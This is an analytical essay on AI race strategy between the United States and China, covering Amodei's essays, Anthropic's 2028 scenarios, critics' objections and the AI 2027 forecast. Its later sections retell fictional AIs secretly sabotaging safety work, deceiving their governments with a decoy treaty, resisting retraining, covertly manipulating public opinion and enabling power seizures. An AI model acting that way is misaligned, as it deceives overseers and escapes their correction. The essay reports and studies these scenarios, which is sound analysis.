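In this example, racing does not make a democratic outcome more likely. It replaces almost all of the chance of an autocratic victory with a chance that AI escapes human control. Someone who thinks a permanent dictatorship is as bad as extinction could be indifferent between the two rows, while most people who think extinction is worse would choose not to race. Racing would look better if haste did less damage to safety, so the choice depends heavily on the size of that damage, which nobody has measured.

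Amodei's strategy is partly meant to escape this trade-off. Denying China chips slows it down, and the democracies can use the extra time to build AI more carefully while still finishing first. He thinks the delay could last a few years at most, because China will eventually make its own chips. But the current lead is short. He puts China several years behind in making frontier chips in quantity, but Epoch AI found Chinese models only seven months behind on average. A coalition seven months ahead can't spend two years on safety and still finish first. The plan therefore needs much tighter export controls than those in force in January 2026, when Amodei complained that American policymakers had largely rejected even common-sense measures.

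#### Whether rivals would stop

Some people would rather nobody built the technology. Amodei replies that if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries "would simply keep going", because AI is too valuable to them and nobody has a way to enforce a halt. This is a strong argument against the democracies stopping alone, but a weaker one against Tegmark, who wants each country to adopt safety standards out of self-interest, as each already does for drugs and aircraft.

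Under Tegmark's proposal, developers would go "full steam ahead" with what he calls tool AI, which people can control and use for specific goals, such as designing drugs or driving cars. AGI would have to wait until its makers could give a quantitative guarantee of safety, just as regulators already require jet engines to have less than a 0.0001 percent chance of failing per hour. He expects that once the United States and China each had such rules, they would harmonise them and press the rest of the world to follow. He thinks waiting a couple of decades would be worth it.

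Amodei is sceptical that countries would agree to restrain AI, but he thinks they might agree to restrain its use in biological weapons, because "even dictatorships do not want massive bioterrorist attacks". This exception helps Tegmark's case, since dictatorships presumably don't want to lose control of their countries to a machine either. A government gives up almost nothing by forgoing AI's help with bioweapons, whereas forgoing AGI could mean losing the economic and military lead. But how much a government thinks it would lose depends on whether it believes it could control AGI. Chinese leaders would have a selfish reason to stop if they agreed with Tegmark about control, but not if they agreed with Amodei. Better evidence about whether AGI can be controlled could therefore do more for a treaty than trust between governments.

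*Alex Amadori's Shortform* repeated the objection against the June essay. Amadori works at ControlAI, which campaigns for limits on superintelligence. He wants a global restriction on developing powerful AI, whereas Amodei's proposed regulation centres on testing models and blocking their release. Amadori adds that the losing side has a reason to attack with everything it has before the coalition's advantage becomes decisive, a danger the essay leaves out. Amodei's own descriptions strengthen that reason. He compares a country without powerful AI to mice at war with humans, and suggests that AI might find nuclear submarines or blind the satellites that detect launches. A government that believed this and saw itself falling behind would have to wonder how long its nuclear weapons would keep protecting it.

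### Good states, bad states and everyone else

*AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination*, a response to the January essay from the leftist magazine Current Affairs, objects to the way the strategy chooses its enemies. It argues that Amodei divides countries into "Good Democracies" and "Bad Autocracies", when authoritarianism is an internal characteristic of a country and tells you little about whether it threatens others. The article would judge states by their aggression instead, and by that test it considers the United States far more dangerous than China, citing the Vietnam War, the wars after 2001, the seizure of Venezuela's president and the threats to take Greenland. It also says the word "entente" recalls the alliances of 1914, and warns of a security dilemma, in which each side arms for defence and the other takes it for preparation to attack.

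Part of the Current Affairs criticism is mistaken. Amodei fears that an AI-armed autocracy might conquer other countries, but also that its own people might never be free, and the magazine quotes him on the second point. It also predicts from past conduct how China would behave with a large lead in AI, though neither China nor the United States has been in that position. But the magazine is right that regime type is a poor measure of how a state treats foreigners. Free elections in the United States gave Venezuelans no say over what US armed forces did in their country. For people outside the coalition, claim 3 could be entirely true and claim 4 false.

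Jordan Ryan makes a similar point less polemically in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (2026). He welcomes Amodei's June proposal that governments should be able to block unsafe models. That proposal is also hard to reconcile with Tegmark's suspicion that AI companies praise racing to avoid regulation. Ryan thinks the international half of the proposal is much weaker. He argues that an engineered virus or an uncontrolled AI would harm members and non-members alike, so inspectors need access wherever the danger is, including in countries the coalition distrusts. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and its inspections were designed for rivals as well as friends. People are also more likely to obey rules they helped write, but developing countries appear in Amodei's plan mainly as recipients of benefits.

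Amodei hopes that everyone will eventually join, but late joiners would be accepting standards the founders had already set. Inspection is hard under any arrangement, as Ryan concedes. Negotiators spent about a decade on a way to verify compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention before a democracy, the United States, rejected the draft in 2001.

In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI risk, fully supports the strategy's most important policy, which is that the United States shouldn't sell chips to China. But he thinks an aggressively adversarial framing makes a good outcome less likely, and he expects the United States to be the country most likely to use AI to impose its will on others. He calls it "curious" that Amodei, who runs an AI company, put AI companies fourth on his list. By June, Amodei was writing that neither governments nor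 companies could safely have full control of AI. Mowshowitz's largest complaint is that Amodei's essay describes grave dangers but ends by returning to the race, with only "a slight moderation".

Mowshowitz also raises a problem for claim 3 that no red line would fix. Amodei mostly worries that a democratic government will abuse its AI. Mowshowitz expects the foundations of democracy to fail by default, even without such abuse, because the state and the economy will no longer need most people's work, ideas or cooperation. Amodei accepts a version of this elsewhere in his January essay, writing that democracy rests on the population being necessary to the economy. His remedies there include progressive taxation, more philanthropy and companies that stay out of partisan politics. Mowshowitz agrees that redistribution could keep everyone comfortable, but he doesn't think any distribution of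 wealth would restore people's leverage.

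## Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic published *2028*, its own version of the strategy, on 14 May 2026, between Amodei's January and June essays. Donald Trump was visiting China at the time and Congress was debating controls on AI chips, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington*. The company expects transformative AI, its "country of geniuses in a data center", to exist by 2028, and it describes two versions of that year, which diverge because of decisions in Washington. The American government stops Chinese laboratories from getting American chips and models in the first version but not in the second.

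### From chips to a lead of one or two years

Chinese laboratories have far less compute than American ones, yet their models are only months behind. Anthropic credits them with world-class talent but thinks they keep up mainly through two workarounds. One is access to American chips, which they smuggle into China or rent in data centres abroad. Federal prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Renting was easier because American export law in May 2026 covered the sale of chips but not their remote use. The other workaround is distillation, in which a laboratory trains its model on a better model's answers. In February, according to The Decoder, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

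If the United States closed both routes, Chinese laboratories would depend on Chinese chips, which are scarce. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, will produce 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. The figures appear in the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which generously assumes that Huawei makes 800,000 AI chips in 2025, double the highest public estimate, and four million in 2027. Huawei still falls further behind Nvidia, whose output grows faster. Epoch AI later estimated that if Huawei could use only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, its output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

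Anthropic also cites a study of how much compute each country could actually use. With tighter controls, the United States would have roughly 11 times as much as China's AI sector. This ratio is more useful for predicting the lead than the 25 to 1 or 50 to 1 that the Huawei figures imply. It is much smaller, presumably because Nvidia sells to the whole world and China has other chipmakers and a stock of American chips.

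Anthropic doesn't show how an elevenfold compute advantage becomes a lead of 12 to 24 months, but a rough calculation suggests the two figures are compatible. Suppose a laboratory with one-eleventh of the compute can match today's best model once its own compute has grown elevenfold. That takes two years if its compute grows 3.3-fold a year, and one year if it grows 11-fold. The real delay could be shorter, since better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach a given level. Anthropic instead expects algorithms to lengthen the delay, because the side with more compute should also find better ones first, increasingly so as models do more of the research.

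The company also describes a diplomatic feedback loop in the first scenario. A commanding lead makes the United States and its allies more attractive partners, so more countries buy American AI and join the coalition that sets the rules. Scientists move to where frontier AI is being developed. The bigger market and coalition then extend the lead, and Washington gains leverage over Beijing on AI governance and trade. Countries in this scenario join largely because American AI is better, whereas in Amodei's 2024 essay they received the benefits of AI in exchange for supporting the promotion of democracy.

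In this loop, claim 2, that the democracies act as a coalition, follows from claim 1, that their developers hold the frontier. Anthropic describes the loop only as strengthening the lead and the coalition, but it could also weaken them. If the allies quarrelled and some dropped their export controls, the lead would shrink and the coalition would have less to offer its other members.

### The fourth front

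Anthropic divides the competition into four fronts. It considers intelligence the most important, but says a country could make up for weaker models by using them faster or selling them more widely.

| Front | Question | First future | Second future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | Who builds the most capable models? | American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and the lead is growing | Chinese models are a few months behind |
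| Domestic adoption | Who makes the best use of AI in business and government? | AI drives rapid growth and scientific progress at home | China adopts AI faster, which shifts the balance of power its way |
| Global distribution | Whose chips and models does the world economy run on? | American ones, outside a narrow group of autocracies | Huawei and Alibaba data centres spread, especially in poorer countries |
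| Resilience | Who stays politically stable through the economic transition? | Not described | Not described |

Anthropic introduces the second scenario as one in which Chinese companies catch up with American ones and even overtake them, but in the scenario itself they remain slightly behind. Developers in democracies therefore lead in both scenarios, and only the size of their lead differs. In the second, China gains ground through low prices. Its laboratories run on American chips that they have bought, smuggled or rented, so it can export its own older chips, along with models that are good enough for most customers.

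Anthropic gives resilience two sentences, saying it "won't focus on it in this essay" and then calling stability, cohesion and good policymaking a critical advantage. This is the only front on which the condition of American politics would have come up, though leaving out a difficult subject is reasonable in a paper about export controls. Neither scenario mentions an American election, although the first describes the Trump administration's AI policies as succeeding in 2028.

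Even a full discussion of resilience might not have covered claim 3, that the leading democracies stay democracies. Anthropic defines resilience as political stability, and autocracies can be stable. If a US president silenced the courts and ended serious opposition, the country might still be resilient by this definition, at least for a while.

### The two empty cells

The two futures vary the democratic lead and hold democracy constant. Varying both gives four possible endings, of which Anthropic describes two.

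| | The leading democracies stay democratic | The leading democracy stops being one |
|---|---|---|
| They have a commanding lead in AI | First future | Not described |
| China is neck and neck | Second future | Not described |

The top right cell deserves the most attention because the United States would have the same advantages there as in the first scenario, but they would strengthen a government that its citizens could no longer remove. The world economy would run on American AI, foreign talent would keep arriving, and no rival could match American models for a year or two.

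An example with invented numbers shows how the missing column affects the policy advice. Suppose democracies have a 60 percent chance of a commanding lead, and the leading democracy has a 90 percent chance of surviving whether or not it gets one. The chance of the good ending is 0.6 × 0.9, or 54 percent. Now suppose Anthropic's policies raise the chance of a commanding lead to 90 percent. If they have no effect on democracy, the chance of the good ending rises to 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 percent. But if they also reduce democracy's chance of survival to 60 percent, the chance of the good ending is 0.9 × 0.6, or 54 percent, the same as before the policies.

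| Ending | Without the policies | With the policies, democracy unaffected | With the policies, democracy weakened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commanding lead, democracy survives | 54% | 81% | 54% |
| Commanding lead, democracy fails | 6% | 9% | 36% |
| Neck and neck, democracy survives | 36% | 9% | 6% |
| Neck and neck, democracy fails | 4% | 1% | 4% |

The last column looks no better than the first on good endings alone, and it is probably worse once the disappointing endings are included. Without the policies, the most likely disappointing ending is a democracy that faces a strong rival but whose voters can still change course, while in the last column it is a former democracy with no rival close enough to restrain it.

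A fall from 90 to 60 percent is an extreme case. Export controls on chips have no obvious effect on American elections, and if the chance of survival fell only to 80 percent, the policies would still raise the chance of the good ending from 54 to 72 percent. A greater risk comes from the rest of the first future, in which a handful of companies hold all the frontier models and the government adopts AI quickly. Anthropic could also argue that a comfortable lead protects democracy, since governments that feel an enemy close behind tend to claim emergency powers. A lead could therefore help or harm democracy. Anthropic draws three policies from the two futures, which are to close the chip loopholes, stop distillation and promote American AI exports. None of them limits what an American government may do with AI at home, though Amodei proposed such limits a month later.

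### Ding's objections

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, criticizes the paper in *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, published in his newsletter, ChinAI. He compares the company's confidence to religious dogma and questions seven of its assumptions. Several concern timing. In January 2025, Amodei was predicting transformative AI for 2026 or 2027, and the company's date is now 2028. Ding, who has worked on AI governance since 2017, says he has heard throughout that time that artificial general intelligence was two years away. He thinks the short window helps Anthropic present its policies as emergency measures.

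He also doubts that armies and economies would absorb new AI as quickly as Anthropic thinks. The company writes that a government could field a new military capability "in weeks, not years". In his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, Ding covers more than ten general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, and finds that they spread slowly. Electricity took decades to transform armed forces, and did so mostly through communications, transport and logistics rather than new weapons. He notes that the source for "weeks" is a discussion of the war in Ukraine, where he thinks people have exaggerated the role of AI in drones.

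Ding allows that AI could be different if it speeds up its own development. But he points to an experiment at OpenAI in which three engineers built a software product without writing any of the code by hand. They had to reorganise their work around directing and checking the AI, and for a time they spent every Friday cleaning up what it had produced. Ding expects a whole economy or army to take much longer to reorganise. A reader who admires the book commented on the article that Ding was still not taking seriously the prospect of massive improvement on a short timeline, and that this looked like an analytical mistake.

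The reader has a point about capability. Anthropic reports that its Mythos Preview model helped Firefox's developers fix more security bugs in April 2026 than in all of 2025. The history of electricity is a weak guide to how fast AI will improve, because past technologies could not design their own successors, but it is a better guide to how fast organisations will change. How soon AI matters therefore depends on how it is used. An intelligence agency that already runs hacking operations could start using a better model within days, while a drone fleet needs factories and trained troops.

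Slow diffusion would make export controls less attractive, as Ding argues, because China would have time to build its own chip industry before AI had a decisive effect. It would also make claim 3 harder to satisfy. Suppose, to invent another number, that the leading democracy has a 2 percent chance of breaking down each year. It would have a 96 percent chance of lasting two years and a 74 percent chance of lasting 15. It is easier to take American democracy for granted over Anthropic's short window than over Ding's longer one, which includes several more presidential elections.

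The second future depends on China being better than the United States at putting AI to use. Ding has long disputed this in ChinAI. He points out that Chinese businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate, and he has found that China's military uses civilian technology less efficiently than America's does. If he is right, Chinese models a few months behind would be less of a threat than Anthropic fears.

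Ding's broadest objection is to the choice between two futures, American AI or authoritarian AI. In practice, he writes, people mix the two. Perplexity, an American company, offers its subscribers a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and it once offered a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained to remove the censorship. Ding worries about AI surveillance, but he thinks it is a big leap from China keeping pace in AI to repression taking hold around the world. He calls the assumption technological determinism, the belief that a technology determines the politics that follow from it. For similar reasons, Americans once expected the internet to spread democracy.

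### Whether a longer lead makes AI safer

Anthropic also argues that a long lead would improve safety. If Chinese laboratories were close behind, American companies would feel pressure to release models without proper testing, and governments would hesitate to regulate them. Anthropic adds that Chinese laboratories take fewer precautions. Only three of the 13 leading ones had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. When testers used a common jailbreak, a trick for getting round a model's safeguards, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models.

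Ding isn't convinced that a large American lead would make AI safer, and he supports his doubt with a mathematical model from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In the model, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

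Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. A rival's success is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The model's equilibrium is the point at which no team could do better by changing its safety level while the others kept theirs.

When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, this point is *s* = *μ*/(*en*), capped at 1. Each team weighs a better chance of winning against a greater chance that its AI will fail if it wins. Safety falls as the number of teams or the enmity between them grows. It rises with *μ*, because skill then does more to decide the race and skimping on safety gains little.

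The version in which every team knows every team's capabilities is probably closest to the present, since companies release models that their competitors can test. Let *Δ* be the leader's capability advantage over the runner-up. The runner-up could overtake by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − *Δ*. Overtaking would be worth about *s* − *Δ* to the runner-up, and letting the leader win would be worth *s*(1 − *e*). The two are equal when *s* = *Δ*/*e*, so this is the highest safety level the leader can choose without tempting the runner-up to overtake.

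If the leader's advantage *Δ* is 0.3 and the enmity *e* is 1, the leader's safety is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70 percent. Doubling the advantage to 0.6 reduces that chance to 40 percent. This supports Anthropic's case, but halving the enmity would have the same effect. A policy that doubled both the advantage and the enmity would leave the risk unchanged. Ding warns that tighter chip controls will undermine cooperation with China on safety, and in the model, worse relations could cancel the benefit of a longer lead.

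However, the sentence he quotes from Armstrong and colleagues concerns the number of teams, in the version where each knows only its own capability, so it isn't evidence against a long lead. With *e* at 0.5 and *μ* at 1, their formulas give a 56 percent chance of disaster for two teams and 72 percent for five. With *μ* at 5, they give 3 percent for two teams and about 1 percent for five. The risk can fall as teams are added because only weak teams cut corners in this version, and a weak team is less likely to win against many opponents.

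A bigger problem for Anthropic's argument is that *Δ* is the gap between the two best teams, and in the first scenario every frontier laboratory is American. Denying chips to China does nothing to widen the gap between Anthropic and OpenAI. The extra time would make AI safer only if the companies agreed to slow down together or the government made them. As Anthropic hopes, a government with less to fear from China might be more willing to force a slowdown, but it might also use the time to extend its lead.

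### Whether a technology carries its builder's politics

Anthropic wants democracies to lead mainly because it thinks the political systems in which people build the most advanced AI "will shape the rules and norms" for its development and use. As an example, it writes that Chinese exports of surveillance technology have helped autocrats elsewhere stifle dissent. Nobody can test the claim about rules and norms on AI that doesn't exist yet, but several researchers have studied such exports.

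The best evidence for Anthropic's view comes from *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025), which covers 1,636 international deals in surveillance AI from 2008 to 2021, collected mostly from company announcements. China accounted for 250 of them and the United States for 215. Relative to its exports of other advanced technologies, such as robots, China was 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a mature democracy. For the United States, the difference was close to zero. Autocracies and weak democracies also bought more Chinese surveillance AI in years of political unrest, but not more American surveillance AI.

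The evidence on what happened afterwards is less favourable. In autocracies and weak democracies that bought more Chinese systems during unrest, the quality of elections declined. Beraja and colleagues found a similar decline where such governments had bought from American companies, though that result is much less certain. They found no decline in mature democracies that had bought from China. They think it more likely that governments tightening their control bought surveillance systems and weakened elections as part of the same effort, and they don't conclude that the technology caused the declines.

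Carter and Carter's *Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship* comes closer to establishing cause and effect. It examined 153 Huawei projects in 64 countries between 2000 and 2017, using countries without such projects to estimate what would have happened in each recipient country without Huawei. In autocracies, the projects increased internet filtering, internet shutdowns and social media monitoring by 20 to 25 percent of the usual difference between an autocracy and a democracy. The study found no clear or consistent effect in democracies.

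Strong institutions may have protected the democracies. In Costa Rica, the fourth-largest recipient, the president set up a unit in 2018 that compiled citizens' confidential data. Prosecutors raided his offices in 2020, the legislature held hearings, and he closed the unit. Zambia also had an elected government at the time but weaker institutions, and Huawei's engineers helped its security forces intercept journalists' encrypted messages. Across democracies, Carter and Carter found less digital repression after Huawei projects where civil society, the courts and the press were strong.

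Their results rely on experts' ratings of repression and an incomplete record of secret contracts. They found that internet access and telephone lines in general didn't have the same effect as Huawei's projects, so the supplier may matter somewhat. But they didn't compare Huawei with Western sellers of surveillance equipment.

The history of China's surveillance system is harder to reconcile with Anthropic's claim. Kang (2025) reported for the Associated Press, in *Amazon, IBM, and Dell helped build China’s surveillance state brick by brick*, that American companies had largely designed and built the system over 25 years. According to leaked government blueprints, IBM worked with a Chinese defence contractor in 2009 on the Golden Shield, the main policing system, which the authorities used to censor the internet and track dissidents. American technology also made the mass detention of Uyghurs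 possible in Xinjiang, the region that Anthropic gives as its example of the Communist Party's vision for AI. The companies that responded said they had obeyed the law. IBM called any such dealings "old, stale interactions" and said it had barred sales to the police in Xinjiang and Tibet since 2015.

This history supports Anthropic's wish to keep chips from China, since Kang found that American sales slowed considerably after the 2019 sanctions. But it also counts against relying on the builder's values, because the companies came from a democracy and their customers still used the products for repression. Anthropic's third policy is to promote American AI exports, and these could be misused in the same way wherever the buyer is a government with weak courts and no free press.

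Frontier AI might give its makers more control than IBM had. A company that runs a model in its own data centres can refuse a customer or cut one off, which nobody can do with a camera that is already installed. The builder's government may also get the first use of a new model. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese laboratory had developed Mythos Preview, the Communist Party would have had early access to the model's hacking abilities, and Ding concedes that this has some validity. These are reasons to care where frontier models are built, but they apply equally to an American government that wanted the first use of a model, or wanted a company to cut off the government's critics.

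The export studies suggest that surveillance technology does the most harm where courts, journalists and civic groups are too weak to stop its misuse. If that is also true in the country that builds the technology, the effect of a long American lead on Americans depends heavily on the strength of their own institutions, which is the same in both of Anthropic's scenarios.

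## The American-led ending of AI 2027

Anthropic's two futures don't specify who inside the United States would control the leading models. *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project released on 3 April 2025, addresses that question almost month by month. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote it as a forecast, starting from the present and repeatedly asking what would happen next. During 2027, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, automates its own research and builds an AI, Agent-4, that secretly works against it. A Chinese rival, DeepCent, is close behind. The story then splits into two endings. In the "race" ending, OpenBrain continues, and in 2030 AI kills almost everyone. In the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain replaces Agent-4 with AI that people can control, and the United States ends up running the world. The team wrote the race ending first because they found it more plausible, then added the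 slowdown to show a more hopeful outcome from the same starting point.

America leads in both endings because it has more chips. According to AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*, the United States had about 75 percent of the world's advanced AI chips in 2024 and China about 15 percent, and the group expected little change through 2027. China stays only three to six months behind because it pools its chips in one national project, while America's are divided among companies. But the group expected America's lead to shrink to almost nothing by 2030 if Washington kept enforcing its export controls poorly.

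### A committee created by contract

China steals one of OpenBrain's models early in 2027, and by October DeepCent is two months behind. OpenBrain's safety researchers find signs that Agent-4 is sabotaging their work, and a whistleblower leaks their memo to the *New York Times*. Congress issues subpoenas. Allied governments realise that Washington has been placating them by showing them obsolete models. European leaders hold summits to demand a pause, and India, Israel, Russia and China join them. Claim 2, that the democracies act as a coalition, is false from this point on, because the United States leads in AI while its allies join its rivals in demanding that it pause.

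The White House, which also fears that OpenBrain is becoming too powerful, amends its contract with the company to create an Oversight Committee of executives and officials. No act of Congress establishes this committee, which will soon command superintelligence. The White House considers replacing OpenBrain's chief executive with someone it trusts, but backs off when employees protest. The employees have this leverage because the company still needs human staff.

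The worried researchers ask the committee to stop using Agent-4. Their opponents reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that a pause would give China the lead. The committee votes 6–4 to carry on in the race ending and 6–4 to slow down in the slowdown ending.

### Whose orders the AI will follow

OpenBrain loses its lead by slowing down. To win it back, the President uses the Defense Production Act, which lets a president direct private industry for national defence. He shuts down the AGI projects of the five American companies trailing OpenBrain and has them sell it most of their compute. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI compute rises from 20 to 50 percent. The companies could have sued, but their leaders accept token payments and a place in the merged project, so no court rules on the seizure. No rival American laboratory remains for a dissatisfied government or public to turn to.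 Aschenbrenner expected courts and Congress to restrain a project of this kind, but they play almost no part in setting this one up.

OpenBrain trains its AIs to follow the Spec, a document that lists their goals and rules. The Spec is vague about who gives the orders, and some of the people in charge begin to fantasise about taking over the world. An executive could justify seizing power as a way to stop the President from making the AIs loyal to himself, while the President could justify it on the grounds that nobody voted for the executive. A small group could secretly add instructions to the Spec that make the AIs serve the group while appearing to obey everyone.

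No member tries to give the new model, Safer-1, a hidden loyalty. Some have scruples, and others fear that their allies or the AIs would betray them. Those tempted would also have to deceive the safety researchers who are trying to save their lives. Safer-1 also reasons in English that people can read, so anyone checking its reasoning for disloyal thoughts would probably notice a hidden loyalty.

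The committee then writes rules for itself:

- Changes to the Spec need the sign-off of the full committee, which now has five to ten technology executives and five to ten government officials, including the President.
- An order that the committee has formally approved outranks an order from any single leader.
- The AIs must not help with unapproved attempts to change the goals of later AIs.
- All members, with their staff and AI assistants, can read the logs of everyone's conversations with the most powerful models.

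These rules make it hard for one faction to plot against the rest, but they don't stop the whole committee from keeping power if its members agree to. The technical obstacle also weakens within months. Safer-3, which arrives in February 2028, no longer reasons in a form that people can follow, so people rely on its predecessor to read its thoughts and would learn of a hidden loyalty only if that older AI reported it.

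### A fair election with a hidden treaty

The Vice President runs for president in 2028. Most voters want AI development to stop, and OpenBrain's net approval rating is around −20 percent. Safer-3 could be the best campaign adviser in the world, but the committee's members support different candidates, and the shared logs prevent anyone from consulting it in secret. After some argument, the committee gives both major parties the same access to it.

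AI 2027 attributes this partly to idealism and partly to an unspoken threat that someone would talk to the press. Committee members also expect that Congress, the courts and the public would react badly if the committee picked the winner. This is the best evidence in the story for claim 3, that the leading democracies stay democracies, because institutions outside the project still influence what the committee dares to do.

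Although the campaigns have equal access to advice, voters know less than the White House does. In May 2028, the public gets a smaller version of Safer-4, the first superintelligent model, without being told that it has instructions to improve people's opinion of AI. In July, Safer-4 and its Chinese counterpart, DeepCent-2, work out a secret agreement, along with a decoy treaty that both governments can announce. Safer-4 reports the whole negotiation to the White House. DeepCent-2, which is misaligned and doesn't care about China, tells Beijing only about the decoy. Americans are delighted with the announced peace, and the Vice President, who was trailing badly in March, has a five-point lead by September.

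At town halls, people ask the Vice President who controls the AIs, and he alludes to a group of national security experts and technocrats. His opponent says Congress should be in charge rather than an unelected committee. The Vice President answers that Congress would be too slow. Most of the public is satisfied, and he wins the election easily.

A victory for his opponent might not have changed much. The new president would presumably have taken the President's seat on the committee, but the executives would have kept theirs. Moving control to Congress would have meant changing the Spec, and the committee's rules would have required the consent of the people who were about to lose power.

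### The coup in China

Around 2030, large pro-democracy protests break out in China, and the Communist Party's AI systems sabotage its attempts to suppress them. The protests grow into a bloodless coup aided by drones, and democratic elections follow. The American and Chinese AIs have been planning this for years. Similar events happen in other countries, and a federal world government forms, called the United Nations but under "obvious US control".

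Amodei hoped that AI would help dissidents organise against dictators. In *AI 2027*, real dissidents win, but the AIs arrange their victory. During the negotiations of 2028, DeepCent-2 is willing to let Safer-4 turn China into a "US puppet state" in exchange for a few percent more of space's resources. Chinese voters get elections they never had before, a real gain if the alternative is permanent rule by the Party. But they choose their government within an order negotiated by two AIs, one American and the other indifferent to Chinese voters.

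Americans can't reverse the agreement either. To enforce it, the two AIs design a successor, Consensus-1, which upholds the treaty even against later orders or attempts to retrain it. Both countries replace their chips with new ones that run only this AI. A state can normally withdraw from a treaty when its voters change their minds, but if a future Congress voted to leave this one, most of the country's own machines would resist. Claim 4, on democratic outcomes, therefore fails for Americans as well as for everyone else.

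The world of 2030 still has most of the outward forms of democracy, although the power behind them has moved.

| Form | What survives | Where the power has gone |
|---|---|---|
| American elections | Voters choose a president on schedule | The committee decides how much AI help each side gets |
| Congress | It investigates OpenBrain and votes payments for displaced workers | The President and the committee direct the AIs and choose the strategy towards China |
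| Government agencies | Officials still manage the economy and approve medicines | Copies of Safer-4 advise them and do much of the work |
| Public debate | People can argue about the future and ask an AI adviser almost anything | The adviser isn't always honest on "certain topics", and its skill at public relations smooths over dissent |
| Chinese elections | Voters choose a government after the coup | AIs planned the coup and settled the terms of peace |
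| The United Nations | Its name is on the world government | Washington controls it |

Americans still vote, so the ending meets the weak reading of claim 3. It fails the strong reading because Congress and the courts no longer reliably limit the executive. Even so, life is good for most people. Poverty ends, medicine improves quickly, and a generous basic income supports those who have lost their jobs. The government's superintelligent surveillance system mostly targets real crime. All of this depends on the goodwill of the few people who control the AIs, and voters have no way to ensure that goodwill.

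### A takeover by the authors' own account

The AI Futures Project's summary of the scenario labels the last stage of the slowdown ending "OpenBrain Committee takeover". In the summary, the AI gives the committee excellent advice on furthering the committee's own goals, and the group writes that, thankfully, the members use their power mostly for good. Scott Alexander, who rewrote the scenario to make it more engaging, discusses the same risk in *Introducing AI 2027* on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. He expects that successful alignment would by default give power to a few dozen people at most, a mix of technology oligarchs and members of the executive branch. He thinks they would be too divided to be crushingly dictatorial, but that their rule could fairly be called "technofeudalism".

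Two appendices to the scenario give the reasons. One describes how somebody could seize power. The easiest method to imagine is a military coup, since whoever controls the AIs also controls the drones. A leader could also take power more quietly, through politics, by replacing subordinates with loyal AIs and either withholding the best advice from rivals or letting them have advice that secretly harms them. The result might be a superficial democracy, in which the AIs fake the elections or sway opinion so well that they don't need to. Kokotajlo and colleagues add that a chief executive whose orders the AIs already follow could tell them to make the next generation secretly loyal, and that this would probably be legal.

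The other appendix covers who rules after 2030. The committee has the hard power and mostly leaves elections alone. This arrangement is unstable because cheap AI will help people work out who really governs them, and they will demand control. The committee must then either give up its power or use the AIs to subvert democracy. Kokotajlo and colleagues find both outcomes plausible and don't say which is more likely.

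AI 2027 suggests that power could spread if some committee members wanted it to. Those members could alert Congress, and their colleagues might not want to defend the less democratic side in public. Because Congress is large, it is more likely to include people who care about outsiders, so power could keep spreading until it reached the public. But some members would be willing to keep power for themselves, and others might fear that a more open government would uncover crimes they committed while gaining it. The AI could also offer them a method with almost no risk and no violence, as it does in China. The appendix adds that by 2030 the members probably already know how the struggle ended, even if nobody outside does.

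The committee also comes close to failing a test in the appendix. Kokotajlo and colleagues would say the committee had subverted democracy if it hid its power behind an elaborate web of lies and permanently denied people access to honest superintelligent AI. In the ending, the public version of Safer-4 has secret instructions to promote AI, the treaty that people celebrate is a decoy, and the AI adviser on everyone's phone doesn't always answer honestly. None of this is necessarily permanent, but the committee has already begun to deceive the public and limit its access to honest AI.

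### If one or two members had voted differently

A ten-member committee's vote determines which ending follows. If one of the six cautious members had switched sides, the vote would have tied 5–5. The scenario has no tie-breaking rule, but Agent-4 was already at work, so a deadlock would probably have left it running. If two had switched, the race ending would have followed. In that ending, China's leader offers large concessions for a treaty to pause, and most Americans want to negotiate, but the President refuses because he believes he is winning. Public opinion doesn't affect the committee's vote either.

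Replacing a member could change the result as easily as persuading one. The White House had just considered removing the chief executive, who presented himself as neutral but proposed a compromise that would have kept Agent-4 running at almost full speed.

AI 2027 doesn't give the margin of the decision to allow equal AI access. If the decision had gone the other way, only the Vice President would have had superhuman campaign advice. He wins easily even when his opponent has the same help, so he would probably have become president either way, and voters couldn't have told from the result whether the election had been fair.

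Kokotajlo and colleagues think Congress could do little if every AI in the government and the army opposed it, but that it would have real influence over a divided committee, whose AIs wouldn't serve only one side. A narrow committee vote to rig the election might therefore have collapsed in scandal, since the losing side could have revealed it. A unanimous vote would have been much more dangerous. In this story, disagreement among America's rulers is the main protection for its democracy, and it could end if they came to agree or some purged the others.

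### Luck and the authors' later forecasts

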